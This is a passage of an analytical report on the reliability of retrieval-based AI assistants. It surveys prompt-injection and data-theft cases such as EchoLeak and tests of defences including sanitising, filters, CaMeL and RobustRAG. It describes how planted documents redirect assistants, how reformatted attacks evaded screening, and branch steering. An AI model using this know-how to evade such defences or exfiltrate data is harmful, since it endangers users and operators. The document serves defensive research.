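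Keene also alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had complained. He says that by June 2026 the overview had added a location in North Carolina for his imprisonment. Because a model writes each summary afresh, removing one false sentence does not prevent another. Keene is suing for defamation per se, in which the law presumes harm to reputation, so the claimant need not prove a particular loss. This helps a claimant who cannot find out which employers or acquaintances read the summary.

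A Munich court ruled that Google's AI Overviews are the company's own words, which makes Google liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The overviews had falsely linked the claimants, two local publishers, to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*).

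Under the court's reasoning, it should not matter much whether Google's system copied the falsehood from a retrieved page or generated it without a source. This helps people who are falsely described, since they cannot inspect the system. But because a judgment against Google need not identify the technical cause, more such judgments would not by themselves show that retrieval is failing more often.

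### Why the known cases are a poor sample

A single demonstration proves that an attack is possible. After EchoLeak, an operator can no longer reasonably doubt that a stranger's email can get through several layers of defence in a major product. But researchers choose their targets, often because a product is popular or looks vulnerable, and they publish the attacks that work. Four of the products in the table come from two companies, Microsoft and Atlassian. This may reflect how much attention researchers pay to their assistants, and it is little evidence that other companies' assistants are safer.

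Some registers of AI incidents count demonstrations as harm, so treating every entry as a case with victims would overstate the harm. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, an AI-generated entry in a monitor of news reports, classes SearchLeak as an incident with realised harm. The reason given is that Microsoft patched the flaw after somebody had exploited it, but the only known exploitation was by the researchers who found it. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* also classes CoSnitch as an incident, partly because Varonis had demonstrated it.

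Silent failures push the count in the opposite direction. Most of these attacks left the victim with a normal-looking answer, and a theft that nobody notices cannot become a case report. Suppose that n thefts take place and that each has an independent chance d of coming to light. The chance that none of them does is

$$P(\text{no known victims})=(1-d)^n$$

If d is 1%, then 100 thefts would leave no known victims 37% of the time. If d is 10%, the figure falls to about 0.003%. The absence of known victims is therefore reassuring only if somebody would probably have noticed them, and for attacks such as ShadowLeak there is little reason to think so. (The figures are invented, and real thefts would not be independent, since one discovery often leads investigators to others.)

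People misled by outdated information are even less likely to appear in a case report. Moffatt knew what the chatbot had told him, had kept a screenshot, and learned of the error when the airline refused his claim. The benefits claimant with £1,500 a month never applies, so she receives no refusal. To complain, she would have to discover the 2026 rule, remember what the assistant had said months earlier, and prove it. Even then, the office could tell her whether its retriever was at fault only if it had recorded which pages the model received.

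## Tests of defences against planted instructions

Operators can defend against planted text at every step between the corpus and the answer, but researchers have studied these steps unevenly. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 papers on attacks study attacks that start with what enters the corpus, but only 4 of the 56 papers on defences study defences at that step. The rest study defences that act later, when the planted text is already in the corpus.

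### Before retrieval

The simplest defence is to control who may add documents. A benefits office can have a named member of staff approve every page of its website, which would probably have stopped the planted instruction in the car-park notice. This takes staff time, and it can't protect a mailbox or a folder of claimants' uploads, which must accept text from outsiders. The office can still record who supplied each of those documents, which some of the later defences require.

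The operator can also remove text a reader cannot see. *ResumeShield* (2026), a defence for AI systems that screen job applications, cleans each CV in four stages. First, it keeps only the text a browser would display. It then deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones. Next, it cuts phrases that match known patterns of instructions, leaving a marker so that someone can check what was removed. Finally, it puts the remaining text in a labelled block that the model is instructed to treat as data.

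About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were in places that browsers do not display, so the first stage alone would remove most of them. An attacker can respond by putting the instruction in visible text. PDFs need separate treatment because their text layer can contain words that are not visible on the page. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through web content, extracts this layer.

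Cleaning can also remove information the benefits office needs. *ResumeShield* discards metadata, which on a web page may include the date of the last revision, so the office should save the dates before cleaning. A filter that removes instructions might delete "send us your last three payslips", which the claimant has to read.

### Filters for suspicious documents

Retrieval filters are meant to keep planted documents from reaching the model. An early filter measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, on the assumption that planted text reads unnaturally. *PoisonedRAG* tested such a filter against its own attack. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes the results as the chance that the filter rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5, but the filter scored 0.25 on one corpus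 and 0.12 on another. A language model had written the planted texts, so they were easier to predict than the genuine ones.

Newer filters compare the retrieved passages with each other. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) retested several defences with Llama 3 8B, giving the model five passages per question. One detector looked for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 false answers when one passage was planted, but none when all five were, because there were no genuine passages to compare them with.

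Dahal and Xiong also tested an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters passages and has the model resolve conflicts between them. On 100 questions from the HotpotQA collection, with one planted passage each, the attacker's false answer appeared in 60 replies without the filter and 60 with it. The filter removed the false answer from 20 replies but introduced it into 20 others.

This count makes TrustRAG look worse than it is, because it includes replies that mention the false answer only to question it. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed replies, they confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only 6 of the 20 new failures. A language model used as a judge classified 35 replies as endorsing the false answer without TrustRAG and 11 with it. The filter therefore helps on balance, but in a few cases it leads the system to give a false answer that it would not have given otherwise.

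### Limits on what the user may read

Permission-aware retrieval checks access rights before any document reaches the model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes a strict version that retrieves a document only if every participant in the conversation may read it. If a caseworker and a claimant share a chat, the assistant can use the claimant's own letters but not another person's file. However, the caseworker gets less complete answers than she would alone.

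According to the paper, this design "provably protects confidentiality". The proof covers leaks to other participants if the recorded permissions are correct. It does not cover attacks like EchoLeak, in which someone outside the conversation was sent data that the employee was entitled to read. Permission checks would limit such a theft to what the victim may read, which is a good reason to give a caseworker's assistant access only to her current cases.

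An operator could extend the rule by treating whoever wrote each retrieved document as a participant. Once the assistant had read a stranger's email, it could retrieve only what that stranger is allowed to read. This is close to David C's rule on privileges and has the same drawback.

### Marking text and ranking instructions

Several defences are meant to help the model tell documents from instructions. Spotlighting marks or encodes retrieved text to make its origin easier for the model to recognise, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the retrieved text. Both add little to running costs and work with any model, but they depend on the model following these cues.

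Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, an approach called an instruction hierarchy. They fine-tune it on examples in which a less trusted source contradicts a more trusted one, and reward it for following the more trusted one. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), this makes models more resistant but requires access to the model itself. A benefits office that rents a model has to rely on the model's developer for this training.

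Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues therefore imitated the hierarchy in the prompt by labelling each source and instructing the model not to let retrieved text override the operator. They added a program that screens the user's question and another that audits the answer. The table gives averages for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless questions blocked or altered |
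|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Screening of the question | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Ranking by source in the prompt | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Audit of the answer | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The combination clearly works better than any one layer and adds only about 0.06 seconds per question. However, just 100 of the 284 test attacks came through documents, so 11.3% is not the rate for planted text alone. It is also puzzling that the full system blocked or altered only 4.8% of harmless questions, because the screening it includes blocked or altered 5.1% by itself. With the same settings, adding more checks should not lower that number.

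Of the 32 attacks that got through, 12 used wording that the screening did not recognise, and 8 were documents that suggested what the model should do without ordering it. A short warning in the prompt can make results worse. When Dahal and Xiong told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, replies endorsing the false answer rose from 35 to 61 out of 100 on HotpotQA, and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

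### Answering from each document separately

In the usual design, one planted passage can affect how the model reads all the others. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, prevents this by having the model answer from each passage alone and then combining the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the answers are votes and the most common one wins. Suppose the attacker plants k′ passages, and let n₁ and n₂ be the votes for the first and second most common answers among the genuine passages that remain. The attacker cannot change the result if

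$$n_1-n_2>k'$$

At most, the attacker can add k′ votes to the runner-up, which is not enough to catch up with the leading answer. This holds whatever the planted passages contain and however much the attacker knows about the system.

In the benefits office with K = 5, one planted page leaves room for four genuine ones, so the leading answer needs a lead of at least two votes:

| Votes from the four genuine pages | Lead | Worst result after the attack | Guaranteed? |
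|---|---|---|---|
| £1,550: 3, £1,400: 1 | 2 | £1,550 wins 3 to 2 | Yes |
| £1,550: 2, £1,400: 1, no answer: 1 | 1 | 2 to 2 | No |
| £1,400: 3, £1,550: 1 | 2 | £1,400 wins 3 to 2 | Yes, but the answer is outdated |

The problem in the last row is serious for public services. If the office keeps three old versions of the rule online, voting selects the outdated figure over both the attacker's figure and the one on the correct page.

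Simple voting fails when answers are free text, because "£1,550" and "the limit is £1,550 a month" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final reply from the remaining keywords, without access to the retrieved passages.

With ten passages, one of them planted, Xiang and colleagues' defence could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions against any attack. In tests with actual planted instructions, the defence cut the attack success rate from 66–100% to at most 15%. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed on most question sets, but the quality of longer texts usually fell, and replies took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, all now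 old.

The method works poorly when no single passage contains the whole answer. In Dahal and Xiong's test on HotpotQA, where questions often combine facts from several passages, an adapted keyword version removed the false answer from 15 replies but introduced it into 15 others. A claimant's question can also require several passages, for example if the income limit is on one page and the exceptions are on another.

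Having several models vote is no substitute for separating the passages. Mohanty and colleagues gave models from three companies the same five passages. The models agreed more as the share of planted passages rose. When agreement reached 0.96 out of 1, the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time. All three had read the same false passages, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

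### Blocking the way out

Ordinary code can stop private data from leaving after the model has written its answer. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check of the model's output in the application's own code did not fail, letting no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

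That result probably does not carry over to all private data. Code can easily search an answer for a known secret, such as an access key. But a claimant's illness can be described in many ways, and the assistant sometimes has to mention it to the caseworker. For such data, it is easier to control where the output can go than what it contains.

The obvious control is to remove all links and images that the model writes, since most known data thefts relied on them, but this also removes the citations that readers need. An operator can keep the citations by having a program add them, copying each address unchanged from the list of retrieved pages so that the model cannot insert data. Allowing links and images only from approved sites is a weaker control, as EchoLeak showed.

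The system can ask the user to confirm actions such as sending an email. This helps only if the request shows the recipient and the exact content to be sent, and if the user reads it. A caseworker who approves fifty harmless messages a day may well approve the next one without reading it. Exempting some actions from confirmation is also risky, as in the case of Copilot Cowork.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions about actions

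CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the choice of actions from the reading of documents. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted documents but has no tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the operator's rules before every action.

For example, a caseworker might ask the assistant to summarise a claimant's latest letter and send the summary to her supervisor. The first model writes a program with three steps: fetch the letter, have the second model summarise it, and email the summary to the supervisor. If the letter contains an instruction to forward the claimant's file to a stranger, the second model may follow it and write something odd in the summary. But the letter cannot add steps to the program, which has none for fetching the file or emailing the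 stranger.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether this protection survives when several agents work together. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
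| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that succeeded against ordinary CaMeL all worked the same way. One agent correctly treated a document as untrusted, then pasted part of it into a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Chang and colleagues suspected the same problem in the Enron test. The extended version of CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its software rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

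CaMeL makes assistants less capable, because the first model has to plan every step without seeing the documents' contents. On a set of industrial tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The extension lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. An office would notice a loss of that size, although the loss may shrink as models improve.

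CaMeL protects the sequence of actions but does not ensure that what the assistant writes is true. If a claimant asks for the income limit and the retriever returns a forged page that puts it at £900, the second model extracts that figure and the program sends it to her without any change to the planned actions.

A false statement can also select an action that the plan already contains. For example, if the program sends an approval when the claimant's income is below the limit and a refusal when it is above, a planted letter about undeclared income can trigger the refusal without adding a step to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, though it may harm the claimant more than a leak would.

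### When the attacker adapts

Most of these success rates come from fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. Mohanty and colleagues show that such tests can be misleading. Their system screens documents when they enter the corpus, reorders retrieved ones by trust, and has three models vote on the answer. Against the original *PoisonedRAG* texts, it cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. They then changed only the formatting of the planted documents, and all 500 they tested passed the screening. The reformatted attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. The reordering and the vote could not make up for the failed screening, because both drew on the same poisoned set of passages.

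Other defences also do worse against adaptive attacks, though not always so badly. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared seven defences that mark text, detect injections or train the model. When the attacker could see the results and revise the text, the highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, also concludes that adaptive attackers routinely defeat defences that had seemed to work.

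An attack success rate measured with fixed attacks is therefore best read as the minimum a determined attacker would achieve. This applies to the 0% rate for GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues warn may only reflect the attacks in their benchmark. RobustRAG's guarantee avoids this weakness because it covers every possible text, but it assumes a limit on how many planted passages reach the model. According to Xu and colleagues, few defences have been tested against an attacker who knows how they work.

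### Tracing a bad answer to its source

When a defence fails, the operator has to find the text responsible. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method that starts from a record of each answer and the exact passages the model received. After someone reports a bad answer, the method hides one passage at a time and runs the model again. If hiding a passage makes the bad answer disappear, the method searches that passage by sentence, then by phrase, for the shortest piece of text whose removal has the same effect.

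In one example, a system gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage identifies Canberra as the capital, another describes Sydney as the largest city but not the capital, and a third falsely identifies Sydney as the capital. Hiding the third passage changes the answer, and the search narrows the cause to a few words in that passage. The operator can then delete those words and keep the rest of the document.

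Cui and Liu scored the method from 0 to 1 by how closely the text it marked matched the planted text. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.98 on one corpus, depending on the attack, and between 0.69 and 0.96 on a harder one with more varied passages. Older methods that mark whole passages scored at most 0.14 on the first corpus, mainly because they also mark so much harmless text.

The procedure does not require the responsible text to be malicious. If a claimant complained about the £1,400 figure, the procedure would probably lead the office to the 2024 rule, although Cui and Liu tested it only on planted text. But somebody has to notice the problem first, which is unlikely after a theft like EchoLeak.

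### Solved or contained?

Researchers disagree about whether prompt injection can be solved or only contained. David C doubts there will ever be a complete solution, and his view is supported by the fact that the automated attacker broke every defence inside the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a more hopeful assessment, describing CaMeL as blocking exfiltration attempts "by design".

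Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as a solution. Nobody has shown that a model can reliably ignore every planted instruction. If a solution only has to stop an obeyed instruction from sending data to a stranger, CaMeL with well-chosen rules comes close, for operators who can accept an assistant that completes fewer tasks.

False answers are harder to prevent because a RAG system is useful only if documents can change its answers. RobustRAG limits each document to one vote on the answer, but this protects the claimant only when several genuine pages give the right figure.

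## Tests of ways to keep retrieved information current

A RAG system searches an index, which holds a copy of every chunk along with its embedding, rather than searching an office's website directly. When the benefits office corrects a page, the assistant keeps using the old text until the operator updates the index.

### Replacing and deleting old copies

The simplest remedy is to reindex each page when it changes, which has to include deleting the page's old chunks. If the old version had six chunks and the new one has four, overwriting them one by one leaves two old chunks that the retriever can still return. Labelling every chunk with its page's identifier lets the indexing program delete all the old ones before adding the new ones.

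Other copies of a deleted page may remain in saved answers, summaries of several pages, and backups, and restoring a backup can bring the page back. Some databases only mark an entry as deleted and erase it later. That keeps the entry out of answers, but it may not satisfy a legal right to erasure. The operator also can't delete copies in anyone else's index, such as the copies of GitHub repositories that Copilot could still reach.

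Re-indexing quickly does not help if the office keeps the 2024 rule online next to the 2026 rule, as it should for people appealing against 2024 decisions. The system then needs a way to choose between the two versions.

### Ranking by age

The usual way is to give newer documents a bonus. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, adds to the similarity score a bonus that shrinks with age:

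$$\text{score}=(1-w)\times\text{similarity}+w\times 2^{-\text{age}/h}$$

The weight w sets how much age matters, and h is the half-life, the time it takes the bonus to halve. With w = 0.2 and a half-life of 12 months, the 2026 rule, now one month old, scores 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 2^(−1/12) = 0.861. The table adds a 20-year-old statute still in force and an attacker's page dated today. All figures are invented.

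| Document | Similarity | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rule | 0.84 | 1 month | 0.861 |
| Attacker's page | 0.70 | 0 | 0.760 |
| 2024 rule | 0.86 | 24 months | 0.738 |
| Statute still in force | 0.90 | 20 years | 0.720 |

Ranking by similarity alone would give the model the statute and the 2024 rule at K = 2, but not the 2026 rule. The bonus puts the 2026 rule first, as intended. But the attacker's page comes second, and the statute comes last although it still applies and matches the question best. The bonus also makes the attack easier, because a planted page dated today needs a similarity of only about 0.67 to reach the top two, instead of more than 0.86.

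Some systems multiply similarity by freshness instead of adding them, which *Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) describes as a tighter coupling. The statute's score would then be less than 0.000001. The same paper reports that the AI agent OpenClaw uses a half-life of 30 days, while Qdrant, a database for embeddings, lets operators choose their own. Thirty days may suit a personal assistant's notes, but benefits rules often change only once a year, so a rule still in force in its twelfth month would have lost almost all of its freshness bonus.

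Grofsky's test results depended heavily on these settings. One set of tests used 4,500 descriptions of software flaws and five questions, each asking for the latest flaws of a certain type. Similarity alone never put the newest relevant description in the top ten. With w = 0.3 and a half-life of 14 days, the formula did so for two of the five questions. With w = 0.7 it did so for three, but the share of relevant descriptions in the top ten was 68%, compared with 84% for similarity alone. On a collection of login records, tested with only two questions, w = 0.3 with a half-life of 14 days never found the newest record, while w = 0.7 with a half-life of three days found it both times. These tests are tiny, but they show that an operator can't simply copy another system's settings.

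A reranker that receives only the 50 most similar documents cannot promote the 51st. The newest relevant description was among the first 50 for only one of the five questions, and for another question it ranked 2,173rd.

Ahmed and colleagues measured what a recency reranker does to the final answers. Their index held one current and two outdated documents for each of their reversals. The reranker takes the four most similar documents and gives each of them a score:

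$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{similarity}+\text{recency}}{2}+\frac{\text{notice}}{10}$$

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. Notice is 1 if the document contains explicit language about superseded guidance, and 0 if it does not. The table gives the share of answers that the paper counts as overturned by outdated documents, before and after reranking. (The shares seem to cover all questions, not only those the model could answer unaided, so they are not comparable with the paper's other rates.)

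| Subject and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With correct dates, reranking lowered the rates by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. This may be partly because the recency scale covers the whole index. If the documents span 50 years, a two-year difference changes the score by only 0.02. Without dates, the rates fell only slightly, and in one case the rate rose slightly. With wrong dates, the reranker never selected the current document in any subject, so it did worse than similarity alone.

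A single half-life also applies the same rate of decay to a statute and a weekly notice. *Chronofy* (2026) found that the best rate ranged from 0 for stable diagnoses to 10 for political events, and that ranking by recency alone made results worse. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) therefore uses different rates for different kinds of fact. In its example, a clinician asks about a patient's current status, and the records of an old and a new cancer treatment match the question equally well, so only their ages can distinguish them. The same file contains a genetic result, which should not expire on the same schedule as the treatment records.

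If the benefits office exempted statutes from ageing, its statute would score 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 = 0.92 and reach the model along with the 2026 rule. But someone has to classify every document, and *Chronofy* needs expert judgement or labelled examples to set the rates.

### Fresh dates on bad pages

A language model used as a reranker may prefer passages that look new, even without a formula that favors recency. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank lists of 100 passages. They then added an invented publication date before each passage, from 1926 for the top-ranked one to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank the lists again. Single passages moved by up to 95 places, but the average move was only two to five places.

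In a second test, four open models chose between two equally relevant passages. The researchers then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025. This reversed an average of 9% of choices for Qwen2.5 72B and 25% for Llama 3 8B.

These figures probably overstate the effect. Fang and colleagues describe no comparison run in which every passage got the same date. The dates ran exactly opposite to the first ranking, so even a random reshuffling would have made the top ten look newer. All seven models are now old, and the larger ones were generally less affected.

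In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Each model received the pages with the right answer mixed with misleading ones, some of which were old pages republished with fresh dates and others fabrications. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 70.8% with no misleading pages.

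| Misleading pages | All pages given to the model | Reranked by similarity and date | Filtered by a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 64.6% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Outdated or off the point | 55.6% | 54.9% | 52.8% |
| Republished and fabricated pages added to the mix | 43.1% | 40.3% | 57.6% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 33.3% | 43.1% |

Reranking by date did not help in any row. The filter, which uses a model to judge each page's relevance and reliability, helped only when there were planted pages. Some of the planted pages had absurd addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", which must have made them easier to reject. With only 144 questions, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. The result for Qwen3.8 27B was similar, but for GLM-4.7-Flash the paper gives contradictory figures for the filter, 19.8% in one table and 41.4% in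 another.

Accuracy fell by 7.3 points when Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web domains of correct and planted pages. The two tests used different sets of misleading pages, but they suggest that recent models rely on a page's apparent source at least as much as on its date. If so, an attacker who can publish on a trusted site would gain more than one who only changes a date.

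The paper also criticises earlier benchmarks, including the one by Ouyang and colleagues, because nearly all their misleading pages are older than the correct one. A system can do well on such a test by always choosing the newest page, a strategy that an attacker can exploit.

Verifying dates would not remove this conflict between freshness and security, since a planted page usually is new. An operator can limit the bonus for new documents to sources it controls, so that a new email from a stranger does not receive it. Security checks can also delay updates. If staff have to approve each page, the assistant keeps giving the old rule until they do. The office can approve pages in advance for planned changes, such as a new income limit, but not for urgent corrections.

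### Recording when a rule applies

A system can exclude every document that did not apply on the relevant date, instead of favoring new documents. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this on 312 questions about German statutes. Its system extracts the date of the events from the question and searches only the statute versions in force on that date.

In one question, a tenant emails an objection to the termination of his lease in February 2025. The objection is formally valid because the civil code stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025. In another, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available to decide. This was unlawful at the time but has been lawful since the law changed in August 2017.

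Filtering by date substantially improved the answers to both kinds of question. Web search improved answers less consistently, and the answers tended to apply newer law to older events, an error that a recency bonus would also tend to cause. One language model wrote the questions and another graded the answers, but experts validated the questions and the researchers checked the grading against human ratings.

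In the benefits office, a filter set to today's date removes the 2024 rule and keeps the statute. Similarity then ranks the statute first (0.90), the 2026 rule second (0.84) and the attacker's page third (0.70), so at K = 2 the model receives the two documents it needs. The attacker's page would reach the model only if it scored higher than the 2026 rule. For the appeal, the same index returns the 2024 rule when the filter is set to the date of the decision under appeal.

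However, mistakes in the records are more serious with a filter, because a wrong end date removes a document from the results altogether, while a wrong date in a recency formula only lowers its rank. An attacker who could edit the records could hide the 2026 rule without planting any text.

### Retiring a fact when a newer one arrives

A system can also infer that an old version is out of date because a newer one contradicts it. *Re3* (Cao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) does this for each question. A small language model extracts facts from the retrieved documents and groups those about the same thing. The system keeps the most recently published version in each group and drops documents that mainly support older versions. A separate component builds dates into the embeddings, so that the system retrieves forecasts for 30 November when asked about the weather that day.

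On weather forecasts, Re3 answered 87.3% of questions correctly, compared with 69.8% for the best alternative. The paper reports this gain as 25.2%, which is a relative figure. Most of the improvement came from the dated embeddings. Used alone, they raised accuracy from 49.8% to 84.5%, while dropping superseded forecasts alone raised it to 54.4%. Combining the two added 2.8 points to the result for dated embeddings. On the benchmark by Ouyang and colleagues, where the questions contain no dates and only dropping old versions could help, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 63.4%. In a separate timing test, the whole process added 0.79 seconds to an answer.

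Cao and colleagues assume that the latest record is true and leave false or malicious records out of scope. They warn that blindly trusting the latest record could amplify misinformation if someone manipulates the dates. Re3 also relies on publication dates, so it can drop a rule that is still in force as soon as its successor is published.

MemStrata, which Yadav sells, retires old facts as new ones arrive, before anyone asks a question. A language model breaks each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "income limit", "is" and "£1,400". When a later statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, ordinary code ends the old fact's validity period and links it to its replacement. The old fact stays on record but no longer appears in searches for current information.

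Yadav tested ordinary RAG and MemStrata on 90 pairs of statements about software. The statements in each pair differed in a single value, such as a version number. When ordinary RAG had to answer, it gave the outdated value for 15% to 40% of questions, depending on the type of fact. MemStrata did so for 0% to 3%.

The test favored MemStrata because the statements had no dates and followed simple patterns. The ordinary system could not tell which statement was newer, whereas MemStrata used their order of arrival. On a set written in freer prose, MemStrata could reliably extract the facts in only about 44% of cases, and it answered 62% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for RAG with a reranker. Yadav considers that set flawed and left it out of the main results, but real guidance resembles free prose more than a list of version numbers.

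Order of arrival is also a risky substitute for a date. When the benefits office re-indexed its old pages in May 2026, a system that relied on order of arrival would have received the 2024 rule last and retired the correct figure. A forged page with a limit of £900 could have the same effect. In ordinary RAG, the forged page has to outrank the genuine rule for each question, but here it would remove the correct figure from every search for current information. The office could prevent this by allowing only its own publishing system to retire its rules.

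### Who supplies the dates

The organisation that issues a rule is best placed to record when it applies. It knows the start date on publication but often not the end date. For example, nobody in 2024 may have known when the next income limit would take effect. Whoever publishes the 2026 limit therefore has to add an end date to the 2024 record at the same time.

People who reuse official documents often have no such record. According to Prior and colleagues, Germany has no public, legally authoritative, machine-readable database of past versions of its statutes. They used unofficial versions from buzer.de, a privately run website. A benefits office can date its own rules but may have to rely on a similar source for the national laws they are based on.

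A model can try to read the dates from the text. The parser in Re3 got the complete date right at least 98% of the time, but it was tested on texts that a language model had generated from known dates. A parser also cannot supply an end date that the page omits. Whoever writes a page controls every date in it, so an operator should record where each date came from and treat a document without a trustworthy date as undated rather than new.

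### When to decline to answer

A system has good reason to decline to answer if none of the retrieved documents applies on the date in question, or if two that do apply contradict each other. But letting a system decline can prevent more right answers than wrong ones. In Yadav's test on configuration settings, ordinary RAG answered 65% of questions correctly and gave the superseded value for 35% when it had to answer. When it could decline, these shares fell to 25% and 5%.

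Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an error costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c and declining is worth 0, the system should answer only when its probability p of being right satisfies

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The additional answers in Yadav's test were right about 57% of the time (40 out of 70). That is accurate enough if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, because the threshold is then 50%. For a claimant who may lose months of payments, an error might do four times as much harm, which raises the threshold to 80%.

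*Chronofy* includes a final check that withholds answers based on evidence that is probably out of date. The check improved precision by 37.5% when retrieval ignored time, but found almost nothing to withhold once retrieval took age into account. Withholding answers therefore works best as a backstop for bad retrieval. The assistant can still give part of an answer. It could tell the claimant that the limit was £1,400 until March 2026, that it has found no later figure, and whom to ask.

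## Data-protection law and official guidance

In the EU, a person harmed by a RAG system can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if nobody can establish exactly how the system went wrong. The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The benefits office's 2024 income rule is not personal data, so a claimant who reads the £1,400 figure and never applies cannot complain under the GDPR that the page is out of date. Her payslips are personal data, so the GDPR applies once the office adds them to the corpus.

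### One claimant and one old payslip

Suppose the claimant now earns £1,500 a month, below the limit of £1,550. A caseworker asks the assistant what she earns, and the retriever returns a payslip for £1,800 from a job she left last year. The office refuses her the benefit. (This assumes an office in an EU country. The UK has its own version of the GDPR and loosened its rules on automated decisions in 2025.)

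| What happens | GDPR article | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The office treats the old payslip as her current income | 5(1)(d), accuracy | Reasonable steps to keep data correct and up to date |
| She asks for a correction | 16, rectification | Correcting wrong data and completing incomplete data |
| She asks the office to delete the payslip | 17, erasure | Deletion, unless the office has a legal reason to keep it |
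| The system refuses her without real human involvement | 22, automated decisions | A legal basis and safeguards, such as human review |
| A planted instruction sends the payslip to a stranger | 5(1)(f) and 32, security | Protection appropriate to the risk |

The payslip is still an accurate record of what she earned last year, and is wrong only as evidence of what she earns now. Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose for which an organisation uses the data. Changing the figure on the payslip to £1,500 would falsify it. A better correction is to complete the record by adding the date she left the job. Models needed this kind of end date in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues. She may not be able to have the payslip erased, since the office may have to keep it to justify last year's decision. While the office checks her complaint, she can also ask it under Article 18 to restrict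 its use of the payslip, which in a RAG system would mean keeping the payslip out of search results.

Correcting the claimant's file does not help her if the index keeps the old chunk. The conference of Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities (DSK) says in *Datenschutzrechtliche Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) that people's rights extend to the question, the answer, the source documents and the embedding database, wherever these contain personal data.

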